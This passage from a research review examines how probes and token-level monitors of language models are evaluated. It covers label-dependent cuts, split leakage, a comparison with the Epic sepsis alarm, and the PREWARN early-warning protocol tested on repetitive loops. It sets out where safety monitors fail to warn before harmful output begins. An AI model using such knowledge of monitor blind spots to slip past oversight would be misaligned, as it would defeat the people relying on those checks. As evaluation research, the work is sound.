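An audit found that 871 (56%) of the 1,557 responses with a readable final answer had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut. At least one such response appeared for 451 of the 503 questions. Earlier versions of the paper described the test as "strictly pre-answer", and Kirin withdrew that description.

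A live detector could use a conclusion that the model has already written, so the probe did not break the rule about the information set. It was doing a different task, checking reasoning that may already contain the answer. This can also be useful. When Kirin used the probe to choose which 70% of answers to accept, 92.6% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 88.4% when it used length and token probabilities. But the result can't show that the hidden states predicted the answer before the model stated it.

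The model also often wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER:" line before it started to reason, so cutting the text at that marker removed the reasoning too.

### A cut that depends on the label

The second fault was in the test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kirin normally cut the text at the final-answer marker, but cut it earlier if the reference number (the correct answer supplied with the dataset) had already appeared. This was meant to keep the correct answer out of the probe's input. But the label came from comparing the model's answer with the same number, so where the text ended depended on the label.

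Suppose four responses all reach their final-answer marker at token 100. The two correct responses mention the reference number in their reasoning, and the two incorrect ones never do.

| Response | Label | Reference number first appears | Tokens before the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | token 60 | 59 |
| B | correct | token 75 | 74 |
| C | incorrect | never | 99 |
| D | incorrect | never | 99 |

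A probe that receives only the token count, and treats shorter texts as more likely to be correct, has an AUROC of 1. If the researcher cuts every response at the marker instead, each text has 99 tokens and the AUROC falls to 0.5. In deployment, nobody has the reference number needed to make the first cut. A rule that called any text of more than 80 tokens incorrect would be right on all four test items but reject every response in deployment.

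In Kirin's data, features based on length alone had an AUROC of 0.687. Some of this predictive power may be genuine, since long solutions go wrong more often, but we can't tell how much the cut added. The hidden states improved by 0.066 on a baseline that already included length, so length probably doesn't explain that whole gain. But the cut could have helped in other ways, for example because correct solutions now tended to stop mid-calculation.

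Searching a response for the correct answer is fine when the search is only used to describe the response afterwards. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) does this to find where a model's reasoning first reveals the answer to a competition problem. The search leaks information when it determines what a detector receives. Choosing where to cut the two locked-car responses according to their labels would leak information in the same way.

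### Labels that changed with the token limit

Many of the GSM8K labels were wrong as well. The original test stopped each response after 224 tokens and counted it as incorrect if it had not reached its answer by then. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 other problems, 60.6% of responses counted as correct under this limit. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the responses with a readable answer were correct.

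The two percentages have different denominators, but 747 of the 2,400 responses were correct and had been labelled incorrect. That works out to about four in five of all the responses labelled incorrect. A probe trained on such labels mostly learns to predict which solutions will be long. A token limit can also cause unsafe responses to be labelled safe, by stopping the model before it gets to the harmful part.

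Unreliable labels sometimes affect a study's findings less. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied probes on long mathematical reasoning. Their stored labels marked nearly 3,000 responses from each of two models as incorrect because the grader couldn't read the answer. When they removed these responses, their probe still missed the same kinds of failure most often.

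On Horizon Logic, Kirin excluded unreadable answers from the test instead of labelling them incorrect. About a quarter of the responses were unreadable, usually because the model had run out of tokens. Excluding them avoids false labels but, like ForeSight's rule that all judges must agree, it selects test items by something that happens after the prediction. On the first 170 questions, the hidden states partly predicted which answers would be unreadable (AUROC 0.713), so the exclusions were not random.

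### Forty-eight tokens with no stated answer

For the new version, Kirin replaced the final-answer line with a cut at a fixed number of tokens:

1. Generate four responses to each of 599 new Horizon questions, and keep the exact tokens.
2. Use a fixed list of text patterns to flag responses that have already stated an answer within the first N tokens. The patterns include phrases such as "the answer is C".
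3. Without using the correctness labels, choose the largest N at which at least 75% of the training responses state no answer. This gave 48 tokens.
4. Discard the flagged responses. For the rest, average the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens, and train the probe on that average.

Every response now contributes the same number of generated tokens, so its length can't reveal the label. The filter in step 4 is also fair, because a live detector could search the first 48 tokens for the same patterns. Kirin fixed the patterns and thresholds before generating any responses, then read 20 of the shortened training responses and found no stated answers. The patterns turned out to miss one format, which appeared in 15 responses, but removing those responses made little difference.

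The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 on questions it hadn't been trained on. Token confidence, meaning the average and lowest log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, had an AUROC of 0.515, which is close to guessing. Only 45 of the 412 test responses were incorrect, so the uncertainty is considerable. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's gain of 0.243 over token confidence runs from 0.129 to 0.365.

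The probe could still have been detecting hard questions. On these responses, prompt length and proof depth (how many rules the model has to apply) had an AUROC of 0.686 by themselves. Kirin therefore generated responses to 1,164 more questions, all from the two deepest levels, and planned the analysis in advance. The new baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question. Kirin also labelled each response by its first final answer instead of the last, which the old software had used, because the model often kept writing after it had answered.

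| Test | Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Hidden-state AUROC | Gain from adding hidden states (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Horizon set | token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second Horizon set | token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second Horizon set | token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| GSM8K, 2,000 new problems | token confidence and problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |

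(The GSM8K test used the first 96 tokens.)

With question features in the baseline, the gain on the second Horizon set falls to about a third of its earlier size, and its interval includes zero. Kirin also corrected how the combined probe weighs its inputs, which may explain some of the drop. Whether the interval includes zero also depends on how the questions are divided into cross-validation groups. Kirin tried 31 divisions, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

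One of the six question features identifies the correct option, which an operator would not know for a new question. Using this feature in the detector would be leakage, but Kirin uses it in the baseline, which makes the test stricter. This is justified because, by the 48th token, the hidden states carry information about the correct option even for responses that go on to choose a different one.

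### Two responses to the same question

A cleaner way to control for question difficulty is to compare a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, as suggested earlier for AERIC. The second Horizon set had 73 such pairs from questions that the probe hadn't been trained on, and the probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%). The baseline did so in 52%. Only its token-confidence features could distinguish the responses in a pair, because its question features are the same for both.

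So the probe detects something about the particular response, and it seems to be related to haste. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect response gave its final answer before the correct one did in 78% of pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It may have detected signs in the early reasoning that the model was about to answer quickly, and quick answers tended to be wrong. It was not simply finding an answer in its input, because nearly all of these final answers came after the 48 tokens it used.

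Kirin ran this timing check after seeing the main result. Two further tests did not confirm that the signal is general. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a sibling model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, and both intervals include 50%. The positive result therefore comes from one kind of question and one model.

Comparing responses to the same prompt would be especially useful for safety, where a probe could rely on the kind of request as it could rely on difficulty in other tasks. When Ri and colleagues switched reasoning on, the usual outcome (refusal or compliance) changed for at most 30% of prompts. Repeated continuations of the same text also mostly ended the same way. A probe on the reasoning could therefore score well by recognising the request. Chan and colleagues tested on prompts that were not in the training data, but their probe, like ForeSight, may still have learned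 which kinds of request the model tends to answer. Before any reasoning, their probe had an F1 of about 50, compared with 27 for random guessing, which suggests that the request alone is quite informative. Researchers may need to sample many responses to make same-prompt comparisons, because few prompts will produce both outcomes.

### A text model with the same 48 tokens

Kirin also gave the prompt and the first 48 tokens to text-only classifiers. On the first Horizon set, a simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.641, well below the probe's 0.758. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, had 0.770, so the probe had no measurable advantage over it.

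On the second set, DeBERTa did about as well as the probe both across questions (0.701 against 0.683) and on the 73 same-question pairs (72% against 74%). Even the word-count classifier ranked 75% of those pairs correctly. Much of the information the probe uses must therefore be in the visible text, though the probe may still take less compute.

The comparison with DeBERTa is less stable than these results suggest. On the first set, labeling each response by its first final answer instead of its last changed 77 of 1,745 labels. DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777. The new labels left only 29 incorrect responses in the test set, and Kirin trained each text model with a single random seed, so both results are weak evidence about which method is better.

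Subhnil and colleagues found a similarly small advantage for hidden states on longer reasoning. Their probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models they studied. A classifier using eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model doubled back, reached 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other. Both gaps were smaller than 0.05, the minimum lead the researchers had set beforehand for crediting the hidden states.

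### Related rows on both sides of a split

All of these comparisons depend on keeping every response to a question on the same side of the split between training and test data. If researchers assign responses individually, they will almost always break up some of the groups. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) gives the calculation for ten responses per question, each with a 75% chance of going to the training set. A question stays on one side only if all ten responses go the same way, so

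P(question on both sides) = 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

The sizes of the two sets look the same whichever way the researchers split, so readers can't detect the problem from those totals.

Responses can also be related through a shared subject. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false statements on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. When the split no longer kept each scientist's questions together, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.904, while another's rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. (The evaluation of the first detector changed in one other respect, so the split may not account for its whole gain.)

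For probes that score every token, neighbouring positions in the same text are related too. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used probes to recover a quantity that changes slowly along a sequence. Testing on positions scattered among the training positions usually gave nearly the same result as testing on a new sequence, but in one difficult case the share of variance the probe explained fell from 0.88 to 0.74 on new sequences.

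*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) keeps all responses to a question together when training, calibrating scores and choosing thresholds. Otherwise, a threshold could depend on questions later used to test it.

Leakage usually makes a detector look better, but it can also make one look worse than guessing. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts what a model has learned. Each example came in two versions, one with a conflict and one without. The layer 8 probe was 24.4% accurate when Yen split the rows at random, and 56% accurate when Yen kept both versions of each example together.

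The two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If the probe trains on the version with a conflict and memorises features of its subject matter, it will misclassify the version without a conflict in the test set, because their hidden states are almost the same. Safety datasets that pair each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure, as SafeSwitch's does, carry this risk unless researchers keep both requests in the same split.

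The same mistake had raised one of Kirin's scores and lowered another in an earlier project. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects that project's study of whether hidden states show which of two replies a person preferred. One probe used the difference between the two replies' states, and each pair supplied two rows, d with one label and −d with the opposite label. The probe had no constant term, so its score for −d was the negative of its score for d. If it classified one row of a pair correctly in training, it also classified the other correctly in the test. Its reported accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 61.5% in the corrected study, which splits the data by pair.

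The other probe classified each reply separately, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. Partners have opposite labels, so if the probe had always given those replies their partner's label and guessed on the rest, it would have been right 13% of the time. Its reported accuracy was 21.75%, which rose to 54.9% when each pair was kept together in either the training set or the test set. The first version of the paper had treated the low score as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. Kirin now recommends checking that no pair is split between the two sets.

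## A hospital sepsis alarm scored before and after doctors act

In medicine, too, a detector's score can depend on which predictions researchers count. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm from the records company Epic Systems, to identify patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored this alarm on one set of hospital stays with three cut-offs. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also excluded those made after doctors had started to act.

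### What the alarm reads

The original Epic model is a logistic regression, like many of the probes in earlier sections. Every 20 minutes it uses the patient's electronic record to compute a score from 0 to 100. The hospital in the study, the University of Michigan's medical centre, alerts staff when the score reaches 6.

The record contains doctors' actions as well as measurements of the patient. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a lactate test (high lactate can be a sign that tissues lack oxygen), antibiotics or intravenous fluids. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so the score can rise because a doctor has already recognised the illness, in which case the doctor learns nothing new from the alarm.

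### What each cut-off removes

Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 adult hospital stays between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis, by either of two official US definitions, occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). For each stay, they used the highest score before the cut-off, because an alert goes off the first time the score crosses the threshold.

Suppose a patient's score is 3 at 8:00. A doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics at 9:00, and by 9:40 the score is 7. The patient meets the sepsis criteria at 10:00, and the score reaches 20 that afternoon. The highest score is 20 over the whole stay, 7 before the criteria were met, and 3 before the doctor's order. With a threshold of 6, the alarm catches this patient if the evaluation uses scores from the whole stay or from before the criteria were met, but not if it uses only scores from before the order.

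These are the results for the real patients:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes everything up to discharge, which typically came nine days after the patient met the criteria. By then the staff knew the patient was very ill and had begun treatment, so a high score did not help them.

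The second cut-off removes those late predictions and is the usual way to test whether a model predicts sepsis before it occurs. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had placed at least one of the four kinds of order before the patient met the criteria. The typical antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point, which left time for two or three more scores.

The third cut-off removes the predictions that followed an order. It is the relevant one for early warning because it tests whether the alarm could have alerted doctors to an illness they weren't yet treating. At this cut-off, the AUROC was 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Only 5% of the alarms were right, so sepsis was about as common in stays with an alarm as in all stays.

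### Whether early cases are just harder

The model might do worse before treatment because it has less data. When doctors placed their first order, the median record of a patient with sepsis contained 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Early sepsis may also be harder to detect from any data.

Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders on record. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on predictions made before the sepsis criteria were met. The gap was smaller in the groups with more orders, which suggests that missing data explains part of it.

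They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The earlier cut-off itself could therefore explain more than half of the Epic model's drop, and the model's use of doctors' actions perhaps the remaining 0.06. This split is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

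The way the test scored patients without sepsis may also have contributed. We calculate from the published figures that the alarm went off for about 21%, 22% and 19% of them under the three cut-offs. Rounding could explain these differences, so the test probably used these patients' whole stays under all three. Half of them stayed for at least 86 hours, long enough for about 258 scores. The typical patient with sepsis met the criteria after five hours, or about 15 scores. The highest of 258 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 15, even if the two patients are equally ill, which would help explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

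Comparing patients after the same number of hours in hospital would better test whether the model can tell them apart early on, much as we could compare AERIC's scores at a fixed token. But these objections concern why the score is low, and they don't make the original alarm useful before treatment, because patients without sepsis do set it off throughout their stays.

### The revised Epic model

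External tests of the original model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Kamran and colleagues got AUROCs across that whole range from a single set of patients by changing the cut-off time for the predictions they scored.

Epic released a second version in 2022, after the period that Kamran and colleagues studied. Hospitals can adjust it to their own patients, and Epic reports AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its internal tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They also moved the cut-off forward to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture:

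| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order | Median warning before first order | Median stay without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 0.7 days |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 1.0 days |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 0.2 days |

(The warning times are for patients whom the alarm correctly flagged.)

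This is the best evidence that a sepsis alarm from Epic can work before doctors act. The AUROC fell by at most 0.03, and the new version did better than the original at every site. Most alarms were still false, with only 13% to 26% correct at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

The AUROCs aren't directly comparable with Kamran and colleagues', though. Wong and colleagues included emergency visits, and many of those patients went home within hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm and were probably easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The AUROC was highest at the two sites with the shortest stays. Even the original model's AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria was between 0.65 and 0.84 in this study, compared with 0.62 in the earlier one. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues also left out patients who met the criteria in the first hour without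 a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Another problem is that the new alarm was in use during the test. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture, the test counts the alert as coming before the doctor recognised the illness. The original model ran silently in the background, so its score could not rise in this way. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have changed doctors' behaviour and inflated the results. They also note that sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, and that all four sites already had alerts from the original model.

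The second version may still depend partly on doctors' actions, because its inputs include medication and procedures (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

### Judging alarms against an independent onset

Moving the cut-off to the first order doesn't remove every trace of a doctor's suspicion. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction Is Not Detection* that staff may observe a patient more often or ask for a consultation before they place any order that the test counts. The result also depends on which kind of order sets the cut-off. When Kamran and colleagues used one kind at a time, the AUROC was 0.53 before blood cultures and 0.61 before fluids. Doctors ordered fluids for only 29% of sepsis cases, typically a few minutes after the criteria were met, so that cut-off removed very little.

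The recorded onset can also depend on what doctors do. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treats never counts as having sepsis. The recorded onset can be late, too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset time given by this type of definition. An alarm two hours before the recorded onset would come five hours after that average recommended start.

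Yang and colleagues split an alarm's apparent lead into two parts:

time from alarm to recorded event = time from alarm to recognition + time from recognition to recorded event

If a doctor suspects an illness at noon, the alarm goes off at 13:00 and the record shows the event at 17:00, the alarm has an apparent lead of four hours. That lead is the five hours from the doctor's suspicion to the recorded event, minus the one hour by which the alarm followed the suspicion. An alarm that only repeated doctors' correct suspicions could therefore have an AUROC of 1 and a lead of several hours.

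Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, a term Yang and colleagues reserve for information that would not yet be available when the model makes its prediction, such as a discharge code. A doctor's order is already in the record when the model uses it, so in this report's terms it belongs to the information set. The mistake is to count an alarm that follows the order as an early warning.

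Their proposal is to have other doctors determine the onset, without knowing what happened next:

1. Choose several times in advance and freeze a copy of the patient's record at each, with only the results that staff could have seen by then.
2. Give the copies to independent doctors, mixed with records of patients who had no later complication. Ask whether a meaningful departure from the expected course had become recognisable. Preferably, no doctor sees more than one copy from the same patient.
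3. Place the onset between the last time the doctors' answers fail a rule set in advance, such as a majority saying yes, and the first time they meet it.
4. Compare the alarm with this interval and with a sign of recognition in the record, such as the first test order. Then repeat the comparison with an earlier sign and a later one.

Suppose the majority of doctors judge that the problem is not recognisable at 6:00 but is at 12:00, and the patient's own doctor orders a scan at 20:00. An alarm at 15:00 has a validated lead of five hours. An alarm at 9:00 has uncertain timing, because it could have come before or after the onset. An alarm at 21:00 is too late. An alarm at 5:00 counts as a prediction rather than a detection, since the majority did not yet consider the problem recognisable. This rule is strict, as the earliest alarm could be the most useful one if it proved reliable.

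Yang and colleagues also require a test in which the alarm doesn't influence care, for example one where it runs silently. They haven't tried the method on patients, and they acknowledge it would be costly. The method also depends on doctors agreeing about what was recognisable, so they ask researchers to report disagreements instead of settling them by consensus.

### Where the comparison with language models holds

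De Negri and colleagues cite both medical papers in their work on language-model alarms. They note that a token-level monitor, like the Epic model, can look good by firing after the failure is already visible. Taking the highest score over a finished response is like taking the highest score over a hospital stay. In both cases, the remedy is to score alarms by when they fire relative to the onset of the problem.

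Doctors' suspicions can affect the patient data that a sepsis alarm uses, but nobody adds suspicions to an ordinary language-model response as it is being written. A monitor that raises an alarm before the first harmful token therefore can't be detecting an observer's suspicions. The late evidence that inflates its score comes from the unsafe response itself. An AI agent would be closer to the hospital case if a separate guard model wrote warnings into the agent's transcript.

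A probe that detects a model's tendency to refuse is partly like a sepsis alarm that sounds after the doctor has acted, because it often flags requests that the model would refuse anyway.

Doctors can also change the outcome that the alarm predicts. If early treatment stops a patient from ever meeting the sepsis criteria, a correct early alarm counts as a false one. A language-model monitor that only records its scores avoids this problem because it doesn't affect the response. Researchers can also sample several continuations from the same prefix to measure its risk, whereas each patient has only one course of illness.

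## Scoring alarms against the moment the failure begins

Kamran and colleagues could tell early sepsis alarms from late ones because each patient's record gave a time for the illness. De Negri and colleagues do the same for text with PREWARN ("pre-onset warning evaluation"), a protocol for testing monitors that score every token of a response. To use it, researchers need to know which responses fail and the token where each failure begins.

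The team tried PREWARN on repetitive loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. A loop wastes computation but isn't dangerous, and its starting point is probably easier to locate than the first harmful idea in a paragraph of advice.

### Classifying, detecting and warning

Let o be the onset, the first token of the failure. The monitor gives each token t a score and flags the token if the score reaches a threshold τ. Its first alarm, a, is the first flagged token. PREWARN separates three tasks:

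- Response classification: decide whether a finished response failed.
- Failure detection: decide at token t whether the failure is already under way, so t ≥ o.
- Early warning: decide at token t whether the failure will begin soon. In the loop study, "soon" means within 256 tokens, so o − 256 ≤ t < o.

An AUROC computed from each response's highest score covers only the first task, because the highest score can fall anywhere.

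The protocol has three steps:

1. Choose a false-alarm budget β, such as 5%. On validation data, set τ to the lowest value at which no more than 5% of healthy responses (those that don't fail) contain a flagged token.
2. Keep τ fixed and run the monitor on the test responses, recording every flag and the first alarm.
3. Compare the flags and first alarms with the onsets.

With 1,000 healthy validation responses, a 5% budget allows 50 false alarms. The researcher takes the highest score in each response and sets τ just above the 51st-highest of these 1,000 scores.

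The two main measures of early warning are

warning coverage = flagged tokens in the warning windows / all tokens in the warning windows

early-warning rate = failing responses with a < o / failing responses with any alarm

The warning window is the 256 tokens before the onset, or fewer if the failure begins sooner than that. Both measures pool all the failing responses in the test set. Here is an invented example with a window of four tokens:

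| Failing response | Onset | Flagged tokens | First alarm | Flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3, 8, 9, and all from 10 | 7 tokens before the onset | 2 of 4 |
| B | 12 | all from 13 | 1 token after | 0 of 4 |
| C | 8 | all from 7 | 1 token before | 1 of 4 |
| D | 15 | none | none | 0 of 4 |

Warning coverage is 3/16, or 19%. The monitor raises an alarm on three of the four failures, and two of those alarms come before the failure begins, so the early-warning rate is 2/3.

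Either measure can be misleading on its own. A monitor that raised an alarm on only two of 100 failures, both in time, would have an early-warning rate of 100%. A monitor can increase its warning coverage by flagging more tokens everywhere, so De Negri and colleagues also report the share of tokens it flags before the window.

### Loops in three models

The study used Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model generated ten randomly sampled responses, limited to 4,096 tokens each, to each of 3,630 prompts on mathematics, code, medicine and instruction following. Between 3% and 9% of the main test responses ended in a loop, depending on the model.

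Each probe is linear and uses one layer. The training label is 1 from 256 tokens before the onset until the end of the response, which trains the probes to fire before any repetition appears. Like AERIC's hazard label, this label uses future information only in training. A "frozen" probe uses the model's own hidden states and needs no extra pass. An "adapted" probe is trained together with small additions to the weights of the layers below it. The model that writes the response has to stay unchanged, so the adapted probe needs a second pass through those layers.

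The rule described earlier that fires only at the token limit has an AUROC of 0.9990 on Apertus, 0.9988 on Llama and 0.9995 on Mistral, but it never gives advance warning. Its median alarm comes between about 3,000 and 3,700 tokens after the loop began, too late to cut the loop short.

De Negri and colleagues also rearranged a real probe's scores to show how little AUROC depends on timing. The probe had an AUROC of 0.9998 on Apertus and an early-warning rate of 24% at a 1% budget. When they shuffled the scores within each response, the early-warning rate rose to 96%. When they kept only the highest score in each response and set the others to the minimum, it fell to 1%. The AUROC stayed at 0.9998 both times because neither change affects a response's highest score. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, because it moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response.

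AUROC is also little help in choosing which layer to probe for early warning. On Apertus, frozen probes have an AUROC above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage is seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

The same problem affects the choice of training method. The team ranked 27 probes by AUROC on validation data and by warning coverage on test data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the team ranked the probes by warning coverage on validation data instead, the correlation with the test ranking was 0.94. At layer 15, the adapted probe's warning coverage was 3.4 times that of the probe with the highest validation AUROC.

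### Which probes warn in time

These are the results at a 5% budget. The frozen and adapted probes both use layer 15 for Apertus and Llama and layer 5 for Mistral.

| Model and probe | AUROC | Warning coverage | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, frozen | 0.9994 | 18.6% | 65.8% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Apertus, adapted | 0.9991 | 52.3% | 69.5% | 214 before |
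| Llama, frozen | 0.9986 | 8.7% | 59.4% | 137 before |
| Llama, adapted | 0.9980 | 48.8% | 65.5% | 236 before |
| Mistral, frozen | 0.9916 | 3.1% | 26.2% | 108 after |
| Mistral, adapted | 0.9942 | 14.7% | 30.9% | 76 after |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes raise their first alarm before most loops begin, but on Mistral they usually raise it too late. Even the best Mistral probe, an adapted one at layer 11, has an early-warning rate of only 39%.

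The Mistral probes still raise an alarm on about 99% of loops. The typical Mistral loop runs for more than 3,600 tokens, so an alarm 108 tokens late would prevent nearly all the wasted computation. Early warning therefore matters less for loops than it would for harmful content, where 108 tokens could easily contain a full set of harmful instructions.

Adaptation more than doubles warning coverage but adds only about four to six percentage points to the early-warning rate. Many of the extra flags fall in responses where the frozen probe had already raised an alarm in time. Many also come long before the window, so they may reflect general signs that the response is going badly rather than signs that the loop is about to begin.

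Early warnings also come with false alarms. On Apertus, the frozen probe warns in time on about 76 of the 116 loops in the test set and raises nearly 200 false alarms on healthy responses. On Llama, where loops are more common, it gives about 169 timely warnings and 181 false alarms. An operator might accept this many false alarms if each one triggered a step that takes little compute, such as resampling the last paragraph.

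Under a stricter budget the warnings mostly disappear. These are the early-warning rates of the frozen probes:

| Budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| 10% | 75% | 72% | 38% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the median first alarm comes after the failure begins on all three models. So whether these probes give early warning depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate, and AUROC doesn't show this dependence.

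The frozen probes' early-warning rates also fell on prompts from two sources they hadn't been trained on, competitive programming and medical reasoning. The rates were 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The old thresholds were too strict for these prompts, since only 0.3% of healthy responses raised an alarm, far below the 5% budget. These early-warning rates are close to those at the 1% budget in the table above, so much of the drop may come from the threshold. An operator with some healthy responses from the new source could use them to lower the threshold.

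### Random alarms and long responses

An alarm can come before the onset by luck, particularly if the failure begins late in the response. De Negri and colleagues therefore compare each monitor with random alarms, which flag every token with the same small probability, set to use up the same budget. Among the loops that random alarms catch, the first alarm comes before the onset in 25% on Apertus, 34% on Llama and 17% on Mistral. The frozen probe's 26% on Mistral is therefore only 9 percentage points above the rate for random alarms.

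Random alarms also have an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.90, even though they use no information about the text, because a longer response has more chances to get a high score. If every token gets a random score, the highest score across two responses is equally likely to fall on any of their tokens. When one response loops for 4,096 tokens and the other ends after 500, the highest score falls in the loop with probability 4,096/4,596, or 0.89. The comparison of long and short hospital stays has the same flaw.

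Length could help the probes too. On Apertus and Llama, most loops begin after a typical healthy response would have ended, so a response still running at that point is somewhat more likely to loop. The token-limit rule always fires at token 4,096, and its median delays imply that half the loops begin by about token 820 on Apertus, 1,138 on Llama and 408 on Mistral. The earlier onsets on Mistral give a probe less text to read before the loop begins, which may be part of why it warns so rarely there.

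A live monitor can use the number of tokens generated so far, but an operator can count those without a probe. The best evidence that the probes use more than length comes from Apertus, where the adapted probes flag looping responses at a higher rate long before the loop begins than they flag healthy responses at any of the first 2,048 positions. On Llama, the rate for healthy responses reaches the same level if they run long enough, so the early flags there may partly reflect length.

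The study compares the probes with six simple rules: the token-limit rule, three that measure repetition in the text, and two that measure the model's confidence. None of the rules has an early-warning rate much above that of random alarms at the 5% budget. On Apertus, one repetition rule covers more of the warning window than the frozen probe (22.8% against 18.6%). But it also flags 15% of the tokens before the window, compared with the probe's 6%, because it responds to any text that has been repetitive from the start.

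The six rules do not include two obvious baselines. One is an alarm that goes off when a response passes a fixed length, such as 1,000 tokens, which would measure how much of the warning length alone could provide. The other is a text classifier trained on the same labels, like the one that matched Kirin's probe. The results therefore show that hidden states contain early signs of a loop, but do not show that a monitor needs hidden states to detect a loop early.

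### When the judge puts the onset in the wrong place

Scoring alarms against the onset of a failure requires locating that onset accurately. In this study, Claude Sonnet 5 judged every response that reached the token limit. If it found a loop, it quoted the text where the loop first appeared, and software located the quotation among the tokens. Four reviewers then checked these responses in the test sets by hand, with one reviewer per response.

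The reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the judge's loops. Most of the ones they rejected were long enumerations or brute-force searches that were still making progress. They disagreed with the judge more often about where a loop began. They kept the judge's onset in 92% of confirmed loops for Llama, 87% for Mistral and 74% for Apertus. On Apertus, 13 of the 139 onsets were off by at least 256 tokens, the full width of the warning window. In 10 of those, the judge placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late.

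Labeling the onset too late makes a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a loop begins at token 900, the judge puts the onset at 1,500, and the monitor raises an alarm at 1,300. The alarm comes 400 tokens after the loop began but is scored as a warning 200 tokens early. On Apertus's held-out prompts, correcting the onset labels lowered the frozen probe's early-warning rate from 58% to 46% and moved its median first alarm from 68 tokens before the onset to 33 tokens after it. That test set contains only about 25 loops, so a few mislabeled onsets can change the conclusion. On Llama and Mistral, the corrections made very little difference.

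The corrected onsets may still contain errors. The reviewers saw the judge's verdict and explanation before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to agree with the judge. Each response had only one reviewer, so we can't tell how often two people would choose the same token. The labels used for training and for setting thresholds still came from the judge.

How early an alarm appears also depends on how the onset is defined. PREWARN's loop study uses the first token of the first cycle, before anything has repeated. If a looped 20-token sentence first begins at token 900, the onset is token 900, but no reader could recognise the repetition until about token 920. Rules that count repetitions therefore almost inevitably fire after the onset. A later onset would make every monitor's alarms look earlier, including those of the probes.

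### How monitors of harmful content count an early alarm

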